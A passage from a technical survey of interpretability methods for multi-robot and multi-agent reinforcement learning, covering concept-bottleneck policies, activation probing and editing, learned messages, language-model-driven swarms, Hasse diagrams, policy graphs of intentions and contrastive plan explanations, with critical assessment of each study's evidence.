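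Kaiser compared these rules with the majority rule and the voter model, which is another name for the copy-one rule. The table gives the results for arenas where 60% of the tiles are one colour, based on 1,000 runs for each colour. A run counts as correct if all the robots agree on the more common colour.

| Rule | Correct, mostly black | Correct, mostly white | Average time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
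| Voter model | 83% | 83% | 193 s |
| Majority rule | 73% | 73% | 87 s |
| Evolved networks (median) | 98% | 87% | 112–115 s |
| Weighted sum | 89% | 94% | 87–93 s |
| Second rule | 93% | 93% | 89–91 s |

The new rules were at least as accurate as both older rules at all four levels of difficulty, and much faster than the voter model. The evolved networks were more accurate than the new rules in mostly black arenas, but less accurate in mostly white ones on the harder settings.

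The success of the new rules shows that the analysis was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the analysis was correct, because the new rules also use more information. Neither older rule uses the floor colour at the moment of decision, and adding it might have helped regardless of what the evolved networks did. Kaiser says that the analysis didn't reveal the networks' complete strategy.

A table with 60 rows would list every decision one of these small networks can make, because its input consists of one of 15 combinations of messages, one of two floor colours and one of two previous opinions. An engineer could then count how often the second rule agrees with the table. The prey's inputs vary continuously, so no such table is possible for them, and finding out how their network combines those inputs requires looking at its activations.

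## What do the robots' models represent inside, and does it drive coordination?

To learn how a trained network's activations affect a group's behaviour, an engineer has to find out what information the activations carry, such as where a teammate is heading, and whether the robot acts on it. The second check is needed because a network may carry information that never affects what the robot does. Some researchers build networks in which certain activations have a fixed meaning, so they don't have to search for it. Others examine ordinary networks after training.

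### Policies with a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck splits a network into two parts. The first estimates named quantities, called concepts, from the input, and the second produces the output from those estimates alone. An early version graded arthritis from knee scans by first estimating joint spacing and the presence of bone spurs.

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applied the design to MARL. If robot $i$ observes $o_i$, it first estimates the concepts $\hat{c}_i$, such as its teammate's position, and then draws its action $a_i$ from them:

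$$\hat{c}_i = f_i(o_i), \qquad a_i \sim \pi_i^{\text{act}}(\cdot \mid \hat{c}_i).$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$, where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reward-based loss, $L_C$ is the sum of the errors in the estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how much those errors count. The simulator supplies the correct values during training, and the robots don't need them afterwards.

An engineer can read and overwrite the estimates while the robot runs. Suppose a delivery robot is waiting at a crossing, and its network estimates that another robot is 2 metres away on the right. The engineer changes the estimate to 20 metres. If the robot then sets off, the original estimate was causing it to wait.

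### Testing whether a team coordinates

Grupen used this kind of overwriting on agents in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games played on a grid. In one game, two agents in a shared kitchen carry tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. Each agent receives its position, its orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 cells around it. Grupen trained ten policies with $\lambda = 0.1$, then overwrote everything each agent estimated about its teammate and measured the reward over 100 runs for each of five random seeds.

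One kitchen has a full set of ingredients and tools on both sides, so agents can earn a high reward there whether or not they work together. In one trained pair, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and soup, and overwriting the estimates made their reward fall sharply. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and overwriting the estimates didn't change the reward.

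The average loss of reward across all policies reflects how much coordination a kitchen requires. When a counter divided the kitchen and the agents had to pass items across it, overwriting cut the reward almost to zero. The average loss was much smaller in the open kitchen because some pairs worked independently.

A loss of reward is good evidence that agents depend on their estimates of each other, but the lack of a loss is weaker evidence that they work independently, because they may coordinate without such estimates. For example, an agent can fetch a dish when it sees that the pot is full, whoever filled it. In a separate experiment by Grupen, three pursuers that couldn't observe one another learned to chase an evader. They still divided the work, because each had learned to approach from its own fixed angle.

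Grupen then overwrote one estimate at a time in the pairs that coordinated. The reward fell only when he overwrote the estimate of the teammate's orientation. The replacement value might have been unlike any that occurred in training, so he repeated the test with the network's own average output for the direction its teammate most often faced, and the reward still fell.

When Grupen trained new policies without orientation among the concepts, the policies came to depend on whether the teammate was carrying soup. He takes this as a sign that trained teams rely on narrow conventions, which could explain why these teams often fail with unfamiliar partners.

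Another possible explanation is that the orientation estimate also contained other information. A network's estimates can encode extra information in their exact values, which researchers call leakage. Overwriting the orientation estimate would then remove that information too. Grupen checked for leakage by replacing all the estimates with the true values, and the reward fell only slightly. But he ran this check on a different game, about cleaning a river. An engineer could test for leakage in the kitchen agents by giving them the true orientation and checking whether they still cook as well.

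The readable policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones for $\lambda$ up to 0.5. Performance fell once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.75, and at 5 or more the reward dropped to zero everywhere except in the open kitchen. At such values, training improves the estimates but worsens performance on the task.

### Idle agents and divided roles

Overwriting an agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position, tests whether the agent contributes anything. Grupen did this with three pairs of cooking agents. When both agents were productive, overwriting the estimates reduced the reward sharply. When only one was productive but the two shared a workspace, the reward fell slightly. When one agent never moved, overwriting its estimates made no difference.

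Part of any loss may come from the disabled agent getting in its teammate's way, as with the removal tests that measure each robot's contribution.

The same technique showed how a team had divided its roles in a game of capture the flag between two red agents and two blue ones. When the red team began to win partway through training, one red agent's performance depended on its estimates of itself, one blue opponent and its own flag, which suggests it was defending. The other's depended on its estimates of both flags and every player, which suggests it was attacking. Grupen confirmed both roles by watching the games.

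The river game was harder to interpret. Agents earn rewards by eating fruit, which grows only if somebody cleans the river. Overwriting estimates changed the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together, as if they were coordinating. Grupen then used a statistical method to link interventions with similar results. This showed no link between the two agents' estimates of each other, but a strong one between Agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution and its estimate of Agent 4's orientation.

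According to Grupen, Agent 4 cleaned the river, and Agent 1 used both estimates to time its run to the fruit that appeared in the area Agent 4 had left. If either estimate was wrong, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2. The link shows only that the two interventions had similar effects. Grupen interprets it as Agent 1 exploiting Agent 4's work, and supports this interpretation by watching the agents.

### Concepts on physical robots

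Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested a bottleneck on physical robots in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the game, two defenders try to stop two attackers from reaching a goal, and a robot can remove an opponent by facing it at close range and tagging it. The researchers trained only the defenders, in simulation, against attackers that moved randomly or swept along the left or right side.

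The defenders' concepts were the position and orientation of each opponent, whether an opponent was in range, which opponent to pursue, and the attackers' strategy. One version of the network used only these concepts. Another used the last three, plus an unlabelled channel for any other information. Training removed correlations between this channel and the concepts to reduce duplication. The table shows how often the defenders won. For the results in the last column, a program replaced wrong estimates of the concepts with the correct values throughout the game.

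| Game | No concepts | Three concepts and a free channel | All concepts | All concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 78% | 86% |
| Physical robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the full set of concepts improved performance, but the policy without concepts was a weak baseline because it had learned to drive in circles and tag constantly, whatever the attackers did. The choice of concepts also matters. The defenders won only 23% of the two-against-two games when the concepts left out position and orientation and there was no free channel to make up for them.

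On the physical robots, the win rate with all concepts fell to 25%, and correcting the estimates raised it to 95%. Each condition had only 20 games, but wins rose from 5 to 19. This shows that the half of the network that chooses actions still worked and the fault was in the estimates. The typical error in an opponent's orientation had risen from about 18 degrees in simulation to about 107. Correcting only position and orientation brought the win rate to 80%, whereas correcting only the other three concepts left it at 20%. An engineer would therefore know which part of the network to repair. Correction didn't help with the free channel, since nobody could correct what passed through it.

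Zabounidis and colleagues also changed single concepts to see how the team responded. When they set the attackers' strategy to "left", the defenders moved left as a group. When they made both defenders pursue the same opponent, the team won less often. The defenders' success therefore depended partly on an internal variable that took different values in different robots.

### Letting the network find its own concepts

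Both of these designs require an engineer to list the concepts in advance. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) let the network find them. Each agent compresses its history of observations and actions into a fixed number of unlabelled concepts, from which it estimates the value of each action. During training, the network also has to reconstruct each agent's observation from that agent's concepts, and the state of the whole game from all the agents' concepts. This makes the concepts more likely to retain information about what is happening.

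The researchers tested the method on a foraging game and on simulated StarCraft battles. It did better than QMIX, the standard MARL method it builds on, and won more than 90% of the time on one of the hardest maps. They report that the method did not reduce performance overall, but eight concepts were too few on complex maps, where 24 worked better. At least some of the gains come from a reward separate from the bottleneck, which agents get for reaching situations where their next concepts are hard to predict. Without that reward, performance on the same hard map dropped sharply.

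As written, the equations use concepts from all the agents to estimate each agent's value. Separate robots would have to exchange these concepts during the task, so the method may not suit robots that act only on their own observations.

Researchers have to work out what each concept means after training. Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, then assign each part to one concept. In one battle, they associated Concept 9 with a particular enemy, and the concept's activation jumped as the agents began a joint counter-attack. The concept may have triggered the attack, but it could also have tracked an attack that began for other reasons. Holding Concept 9 at its earlier value would test whether it triggered the attack.

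The network also assigns weights to pairs of concepts from different agents, which the researchers use to describe how much one agent depends on another. In the same battle, Agent 1's dependence was split evenly between its two teammates at the start. Its dependence on the teammate chasing an enemy later rose from 50% to 54%, which is a small change to base an explanation on.

Such weights can also mislead. An agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so a concept that adds 5 to the value of every action doesn't affect the choice, however large its weight. Attention heatmaps call for the same caution. They show the weights with which some networks combine their inputs. *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Motokawa and Sugawara, 2023) uses them to study how eight simulated agents coordinate while collecting objects. A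 heatmap shows which inputs the network weighted most, but an engineer still has to change a highlighted input to find out whether the action depended on it.

### Networks not built to be read

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for interpreting ordinary trained networks rather than designing networks to be readable. They say that readable designs are rigid, often perform worse, and fail to capture emergent behaviour. Direct methods need no change to the network, so engineers can use them on robots already in service.

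The results above don't support the objection about performance, at least for small tasks with well-chosen concepts. The objection about emergent behaviour is stronger, because such behaviour may depend on a quantity nobody thought to list. A bottleneck can still reveal something unexpected, such as the kitchen agents' reliance on orientation, but only about concepts on the list.

The direct methods include these:

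- A probe is a simple model that someone trains to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry that information.
- An activation edit changes activations while the network runs. One form, called patching, copies them from a run in which the robot met a different situation.
- Circuit analysis traces which components of the network pass information to which others, and tests the route by disabling parts of it.

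A probe alone can't show which activations affect a robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot's network has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both equal the distance to its neighbour in metres, and the robot's speed is $0.5h_1$ metres a second. A probe can recover the distance perfectly from either activation. But setting $h_1$ to zero stops the robot, while setting $h_2$ to zero doesn't affect its speed. So only $h_1$ helps to explain why the robot slows down near others.

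Much of the existing work on multi-agent policies that Poupart and colleagues list does not examine activations. It includes Shapley values, measures of how much agents' policies differ, and simpler policies that imitate the trained ones. Grupen cites earlier studies that predicted future outcomes from agents' internal representations or plotted clusters of their activations. These studies show what information a network carries.

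Chaturvedi and colleagues went further with their two simulated foragers by clamping the activations that track food and measuring the effect on group behaviour.

Most other applications to teams are proposals, and Poupart and colleagues call their research directions speculative. They suggest, for example, editing activations to make the robots in a swarm more cooperative or to spread them over different goals. As evidence, they cite work that steered an agent towards different goals by editing its activations. They also suggest using interventions to decode the messages that agents learn to send.

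Applying circuit analysis to a team raises a further problem, because one robot's network affects another's through the robots' actions in the world. When the four delivery robots block one another at the crossing, no single network contains the whole circuit that keeps them there. An engineer would have to edit the activation that keeps one robot waiting, continue running the whole team in a simulator, and check whether the jam clears.

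Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that direct methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. Bottleneck policies could help. If an engineer has established by overwriting that a policy depends on a teammate's orientation, they could check whether a direct method reaches the same conclusion without the labels.

### Signals and learned messages

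Robots can pass information to one another without sending messages, because each can see the others move. Grupen studied this with three pursuers chasing an evader. Pursuers that could see their teammates learned to catch it even when they moved at half its speed, while those that couldn't failed at 80% of its speed and below.

To measure how much the pursuers influenced each other, he calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's action $A_i$ and another's action $A_j$ at the next step:

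$$I(A_i; A_j) = \sum_{a_i,\,a_j} P(a_i, a_j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a_i, a_j)}{P(a_i)\,P(a_j)}.$$

The measure is zero if the pursuers' actions are independent, and 1 bit if one pursuer picks left or right with equal probability and the other always copies it. The pursuers reached up to 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the alternatives. The figure rose as the pursuers went from being faster than their target to being slower.

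Mutual information doesn't prove influence, since two pursuers may make related moves just by reacting to the same evader. The pursuers that couldn't see each other provide a partial check, because they also reacted to a common evader but scored no more than 0.15.

Some robots send messages whose meaning they develop in training. In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues studied three simulated agents that have to reach three targets without colliding. At each step, every agent sends two numbers to the others, which receive them as extra inputs. Agents with learned messages had smaller drops in reward during training than agents that sent nothing or used a message format designed by the researchers.

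The researchers first measured how strongly the messages affected actions, using a method called integrated gradients. It moves the input in $q$ small steps from a neutral baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up how strongly the network's output $f$ responds to each input $j$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\,\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \frac{k}{q}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_j}.$$

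The messages had no significant effect on the action. The agent's own velocity and the position of one target mattered most.

They then recorded the trained team and applied causal discovery, which looks for variables that help predict others after accounting for the rest. It linked different agents' messages to one another, and the messages between Agents 0 and 1 to each other's position and velocity. Those two agents were heading for targets that were close together, so the researchers conclude that the messages help the agents avoid a collision, and that looking only at how states lead to actions misses this role.

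The two findings are hard to reconcile. Messages can change an agent's velocity only by changing its actions, either directly or through further messages, so messages that have no effect on actions can't affect velocity. Integrated gradients may have missed the effect. For example, if a message pushes an agent left at some moments and right at others, its effects could average out to nothing.

Another possibility is that the links found by causal discovery aren't causal. An agent computes its message from its own situation, so the message may predict that agent's next movement without influencing the other agents. Causal discovery also assumes that the data include every common cause. Meli and colleagues call their tests preliminary. A more direct test would be to replace the messages in the trained team with messages from another run and count the collisions.

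### Robots run by language models

Messages in plain language appear to need no decoding. In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) consider swarms that use foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets to process and generate text, images or video. Large language models are the best-known kind. The article distinguishes between using a foundation model to write the robots' controllers and using one to make decisions while the robots work.

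People can read a controller before any robot runs it if the model writes it as code or as a behaviour tree, which lists conditions and actions in the order the robot checks them. Strobel and colleagues propose checking the code for errors and security flaws, and running it in simulation to see whether the swarm behaves as intended. The simulation is necessary because foundation models aren't usually trained to reason about how the robots' individual programs combine into group behaviour.

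If robots generate new code during a mission, no one can check it directly. As a compromise, the article suggests that people approve a template beforehand and let the model adjust only a few of the template's parameters.

*LLM-Foraging*, by Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), shows what changes when a language model makes decisions during the task. Its simulated robots search for items and bring them to a central zone. Under the older rule, a robot that has just delivered an item may return to the place where it found it. The probability of returning is calculated from the Poisson distribution and rises with the number of other items the robot counted there. If the rule's parameter is 3, the probability is about 20% for a robot that counted one other item and about 92% for one that counted five. An engineer can put these probabilities into a rate equation for the whole swarm.

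In the new version, each robot sends its language model a description of its situation, including its last find and the trails that other robots have left. The model chooses whether the robot returns to the site, follows a trail or searches elsewhere. It also decides what to do when a robot comes back empty-handed or has searched for a minute without success. The swarm collected more than the older version in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena and item layout, although the researchers had tuned the older rule for only one of those combinations. But the engineer no longer has a formula for the probability of each choice, and would have to estimate these probabilities by giving the model the same situations many times.

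For every decision, the model returns an action and a written rationale. The robot carries out the action, and the rationale is only logged. If the model writes the action first, the rationale can't have influenced it. Even when a model writes its reasoning first, the text may leave out the factor that decided the action or include steps that made no difference.

The reasons a model states therefore need testing. If a robot's log contains the reason "a fresh trail leads to a rich site", an engineer can remove the trail from the description and query the model again. If the model still sends the robot to the same site, the trail wasn't needed for that decision. For a model that reasons before acting, the engineer can also change a step in the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether it picks a different action. Both tests need many repetitions because these models can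 give different answers to the same input.

Strobel and colleagues expect communication in natural language to make swarms more transparent because people could audit the robots' actions and decisions, but they don't test this. One obstacle is the amount of text, since 100 robots that each send a message every ten seconds produce 36,000 messages an hour. The messages may also be accurate without explaining what the group did. If ten foraging robots receive the same trail information, each may record a sensible reason for following the trail, and together they may crowd the site. In the foraging swarm, the language models exchange no messages and their prompts don't include what other robots are about to do, so no robot could take into account that nine others were making the same choice.

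Engineers could also look inside the language models. The direct methods that Poupart and colleagues describe come largely from research on language and image models, so probes and activation edits should work on a language model that runs on the robot. These methods require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents its model through a cloud service generally doesn't have. Such a company could only change the model's input and compare the answers.

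## What does the team do, in what order and under what conditions?

An engineer without access to a robot's activations can still record what the robot does. But a hundred test runs of a team produce more records than anyone can read, and no single robot's record covers the whole team. Some researchers therefore condense the records into summaries that people can query. One kind is a diagram of which robots did which tasks and in what order, and another is a graph of what one robot usually does in each situation.

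### Keeping only the certain order

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise runs of teams whose robots share no clock. Each robot's record gives the order of its own tasks, but the order of two robots' tasks is unknown unless a joint task links them. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Extract from each robot's record the sequence of tasks it completed, using rewards and changes in its state.
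2. Draw one node for each task, labelled with the robots that did it. A task that several robots did together gets a single node.
3. Draw an arrow from a starting node to each robot's first task, and from each task to the next one in the same robot's sequence.
4. Delete any arrow that a longer path makes unnecessary.

The result is a Hasse diagram, which mathematicians use for sets in which only some of the items have a definite order.

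Suppose robot 1 does task A and then task C, while robot 2 does task B and then joins robot 1 for C. The diagram has two paths, start → A → C and start → B → C. A and B both come before C, but the diagram doesn't specify their order because no path connects them. If robot 2 had also helped with A before doing B, the diagram would be the single chain start → A → B → C. The algorithm would delete the direct arrow from A to C because the chain already implies it.

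Boggess and colleagues prove that no path in the diagram contradicts any robot's sequence, and that each robot's full sequence appears along some path. The proof covers the record of one run, and the robots may divide the tasks differently in the next.

An arrow also shows only the order in which two things happened, not whether the first was necessary for the second. Robot 1 may have done A before C only because A was on its way. To find out whether C depends on A, an engineer could block A in a simulator and see whether the robots still do C.

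### Answers with "must" and "may"

The method answers questions about the team's usual behaviour using diagrams from many simulated runs. For a "when" question, someone who knows the task first lists conditions that might matter, such as "A is complete". The method then uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas, to find the shortest combination of conditions that separates the points at which the robots did the task from all other points.

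A condition is uncertain if the diagram doesn't fix its order relative to the task in question. A template uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain. For a "why not" question, the method compares the situation the user describes with runs where the robots did the task, and lists what was missing. For a "what next" question, it lists the tasks that directly followed, and adds tasks whose order isn't fixed as possibilities.

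For the team of two robots, the answers would be roughly these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 do C? | A and B must be complete. |
| When does robot 1 do A? | B may need to be complete. |
| Why don't robots 1 and 2 do C when only A is complete? | B must be complete. |
| What do the robots do after A? | They complete C. They may also complete B. |

The second answer includes "may" only because the records don't show whether A or B came first. Nothing suggests that A depends on B, and a single run with reliable time stamps in which A finished before B would rule that dependence out.

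"Must" can be too strong, because it is based on runs in which the condition happened to hold. The "what next" answers can also be too strong, because the algorithm as written treats a task as a certain successor if it directly followed in any run, even one in a hundred.

### How small the summaries are

Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four simulated grid worlds. They found no existing method for decentralised teams to compare it with, so they adapted a single-agent method. The adapted method uses 100 runs to draw a separate graph of each robot's task sequences, then places the graphs side by side. The table gives the largest setting of each task. The last three columns show the number of conditions in answers to "when" questions.

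| Setting | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in comparison graphs | "Must" | "May" | Comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9 robots, 7 tasks) | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging (9 robots, 9 tasks) | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4 robots, 19 tasks) | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Doors held open by pressure plates (7 robots, 6 tasks) | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

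The contrast between 8 nodes and 534 is less impressive than it looks. A Hasse diagram has one node per task plus one for the start, so a run with seven completed tasks always gives eight nodes. Each diagram also describes only one run, whereas the comparison graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue, all 100 diagrams were different, so the full set has about 800 nodes.

Boggess and colleagues suggest showing users a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but when all 100 diagrams differ, none is the most frequent. They point out that the number of arrows took only six different values across the diagrams, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can still differ in which robots do the tasks.

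The warehouse result is the method's weak point, because all 153 conditions came out as "may", which tells a supervisor very little. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots working so independently of one another in time. The diagrams support that explanation, since 20 nodes and 19 arrows are what four separate chains would give, with no joint task to fix the order between them. A smaller warehouse, with three robots and four tasks, produced two conditions, and both were "may".

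The method therefore works best for teams that have to meet to do their tasks. It also misses group behaviour that isn't a task. When the four delivery robots block one another at a crossing, they complete no tasks, so the diagram ends early without showing the jam.

### Two studies with users

In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. On average, they got 4.25 of 6 questions right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the comparison graphs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the format may have helped as much as the content of the Hasse diagrams. Participants saw each diagram converted into a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules in plain language, while the comparison method gave them graphs.

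Participants also rated the summaries on seven qualities, including understanding and trust. Only "completeness" improved significantly, and it barely passed the usual threshold. With seven independent ratings, there is about a 30% chance that at least one would pass by luck.

In the second study, 21 people answered questions using "when", "why not" and "what next" explanations. They did much better on all three types with the new explanations than with the comparison explanations, rated the new ones higher on all seven qualities, and took no longer to answer. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because one question asked people to select every task that could come next and the comparison explanations left out the uncertain ones. The study therefore shows that people can use "may" conditions correctly, but a separate test is needed to check whether those conditions are true of the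 robots.

### Estimating what a robot intends

A Hasse diagram leaves out what a robot does between tasks. A policy graph shows this for one robot at a time. To build one, researchers watch the robot and describe each moment with a short list of facts. Each node is one combination of facts, and each edge records an action the robot took in that situation, how often it took it, and which node came next. The researchers don't need access to the robot's neural network, code or reward.

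Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, use these counts to estimate intentions. An observer first guesses a "desire", which consists of a kind of situation and an action to take in it. The robot's intention to fulfil desire $d$ from state $s$ is the probability that it will go on to do so:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{q} P(q)\,P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } q),$$

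where $q$ runs over all sequences of states and actions that lead from $s$ to a suitable situation, and $a_d$ is the desired action.

Suppose the desire is to dock at a free charger when the battery is low. In the recordings, a warehouse robot turned into the charging aisle 60% of the times its battery was low. On 90% of those occasions, it found the charger free and docked. If it never charged otherwise, its intention to charge is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$.

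The user also sets a "commitment threshold", below which the method attributes no intention. With a threshold of 50%, the method attributes to this robot an intention to charge, but with 60% it doesn't. A lower threshold explains more of the robot's behaviour, but more of the explanations are wrong.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make and serve onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 runs. In one example, an agent stood at a finished pot with an empty dish, and its intention to serve soup was 50.5%. The method could answer three questions about this moment:

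- What does the agent intend to do? It intends to serve soup.
- Why does it use the pot now? On average, doing so raises the probability of serving by 8 percentage points.
- How will it serve the soup? It fills the dish, moves right, moves down and hands the soup over.

The researchers attribute the low figure to the partner's position. The partner was near the dishes and often took one, which stopped it from cooking, so the first agent often left the serving to it. The counts show only that the first agent went on to serve about half the time. Placing the partner elsewhere and measuring whether the first agent serves more often would test the rest of the explanation.

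Even a graph of one agent can show that it depends on another. In a kitchen with a counter down the middle, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. Its estimated intentions stayed low while it waited and jumped when its partner passed something across.

### When a high intention means little

A high value doesn't prove that the robot has a goal. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), a longer treatment of the method by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, includes an agent that chose every action at random. In a few states this agent also appeared to have reliable intentions, because random moves from those states usually ended in the desired action. It was in such states less than 0.1% of the time, so checking how often an agent has an attributed intention exposes the problem. But competent agents can also have a low share of time with an attributed intention. With a threshold of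 50%, agents that specialised in serving soup had one only about 15% of the time.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, attributes the difficulty to the definition of intention, which mixes what the robot chooses with what its surroundings allow. She proposes also measuring "potential intention", the highest probability of fulfilling a desire that the robot could reach if it chose every action for that purpose. For the warehouse robot this is 90%, because only an occupied charger would stop it. The gap between 54% and 90% therefore comes from its own choices. A robot that always turned into the aisle but found the charger free only 54% of the time would have the same intention, but its potential intention would also be 54%.

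Montese and colleagues have also applied policy graphs to recordings of real driving. The desires included stopping at a stop sign and letting a pedestrian cross, and the researchers could use the graphs to find cases in which a vehicle ignored a sign. The method can't yet explain how a vehicle weighs several intentions against one another, such as changing lanes and avoiding a collision. Montese describes this as work in progress.

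### Replacing the robot with its graph

A policy graph is based on the testable assumption that its short list of facts is enough to account for the robot's actions. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, test this by turning the graph into a substitute agent. At each step, the substitute looks up the current facts in the graph and takes an action from it. If the graph doesn't contain that combination of facts, the substitute uses one that differs in a single fact, or acts at random if there is none. The facts allow more than 37 million combinations, so many of them never occurred in the 1,500 runs used to build each graph.

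Domènech i Vila and colleagues ran substitutes in five kitchens, with 500 test runs each. "Greedy" substitutes always took the action that the original took most often. They consistently outscored the original in two kitchens and failed to function in a third. "Stochastic" substitutes, which chose each action as often as the original did, performed more like it, and the researchers recommend them for explanations.

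A substitute that scores higher than the original does not show that the explanation is right. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that the substitute's graph may have captured a different policy.

The test can also show which facts a description needs. In the divided kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues replaced one agent, which had learned to work alongside an imitation of human players. The original pair scored about 108 on average. When the description left out the partner's position, the gap between the original pair's score and the substitute's team's score was also 108, so the substitute's team apparently scored nothing. Adding what the partner was holding made no difference, but adding the partner's position reduced the gap to less than 1.

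The evidence is less consistent for a second pair in the same kitchen. Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that the pair's substitutes needed the partner's position. But for agents with the same average score, the later paper reports a gap of only about 5% without the partner's position and 3% with it.

Even a clear result shows only which facts are enough to reproduce the score. The original network may use other facts, as with the retrained prey.

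Team reward is also a coarse measure of how closely a substitute behaves like the agent it replaces. In another kitchen, one agent behaved randomly and its partner did all the work. With substitutes for the random agent, the team's reward came within 14 points of the original pair's average of 102, which is almost no evidence that the substitutes acted like the original.

A stricter test compares each graph with the original's actual decisions. Domènech i Vila and colleagues did this by calculating how probable the original's recorded runs were according to each graph. The simplest description scored best, although richer ones often produced better substitutes. The researchers attribute its high score to having fewer states, which leaves less to predict.

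A toy example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues shows why predictability can be a poor basis for choosing a description. An agent gains a reward for going up when a traffic light is green, which is rare, and a penalty for going up on red. One description separates green from all other colours, while a second separates red from the rest. A substitute for the agent could act perfectly using the first description but not the second, yet the agent's actions look more predictable on average under the second. A description chosen for average predictability may therefore fail to distinguish the rare situations that matter most, such as a robotaxi's first minutes in a blackout.

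### Regularities without a mechanism

Hasse diagrams and policy graphs describe regularities in behaviour, not the inner workings of the policy, so they can't distinguish robots that act alike for different reasons. Policy graphs also contain no information about actions that the robot never took. To address why an agent didn't take some action, the method of Domènech i Vila and colleagues finds similar states in which the agent usually does take it, and lists the differences. They concede that this list is arguably not an explanation. Predicting what the robots would have done instead requires a model that can go beyond the recorded behaviour.

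Working from outside suits robots whose makers won't share their networks. It can also show where internal records would help. Suppose a policy graph of a robotaxi shows that it drives through dark intersections 85% of the time and stops at the other 15%, but lists the same facts in both cases. Either the choice is random or it depends on something missing from the description. An engineer with access to the car's logs could add a possible factor, such as whether the car's confidence was below a limit, and rebuild the graph. If the car then always stops when confidence is low and never otherwise, low confidence accounts for the split. Changing the confidence value in a simulator would show whether it also causes the stops.

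## Why did the robots do this and not something else?

An engineer can use the planner that gave the robots their tasks, or a simulator that runs their policies, to generate the alternative behaviour the questioner has in mind. The differences between this alternative and what the robots actually did form a contrastive explanation.

For one robot with a map, a short comparison can explain a choice. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) describes a robot on a grid that can move east or south from its square. The robot goes east because the expected distance left after trying that step is 5.7 squares, compared with 9.7 after trying a step south. In a team, giving one robot a different task changes when the others can start theirs, so the engineer has to compare complete plans.

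### Comparing two plans

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, do this for problems in which one program divides work or resources among several parties. Their method is called CMAoE. A user looks at the program's plan $S$ and asks why it lacks some property. CMAoE makes the property a requirement and has the program search for a new plan $S'$ that maximises

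$$\alpha\, q(S') - \beta\, d(S, S'),$$

where $q$ is the quality of the new plan and $d$ is the number of changes from the old one. A large $\alpha$ gives the best plan that has the property. A large $\beta$ gives the plan closest to the original, which leaves fewer differences to explain.

In Zehtabi and colleagues' example, people share a storage depot, and Alice asks why her bed isn't in it. The new plan includes her bed, worth 2 to her, but leaves out Bob's, worth 4 to him. A short explanation states the loss of 2 in total value, and a full one also lists both changes. They contrast this with what they call a counterfactual explanation, which would describe how Alice's own input would have had to differ for her bed to be included.

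In a test of CMAoE, 207 students saw solutions that deliberately treated them badly. For one problem, planning routes for several vehicles, average satisfaction with the routes on a scale of 1 to 5 was 2.14 before any explanation and 2.92 after a full one. Students told only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated" ended at 2.04. The desire to complain fell from 3.89 to 2.85 with the full explanation and to 3.64 with the apology.

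These figures measure acceptance. CMAoE assumes the program's information about the problem is correct, so if that information is wrong, the explanation may persuade people to accept a bad plan.

### When the planner has the wrong information

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows for such mistakes. Its system explains plans for teams made up of different kinds of robots. A plan sets out which robot does which task, when each task starts and ends, and what routes the robots take. The planner works from a specification that lists the robots' capabilities and speeds, what each task requires, and which tasks must come before others.

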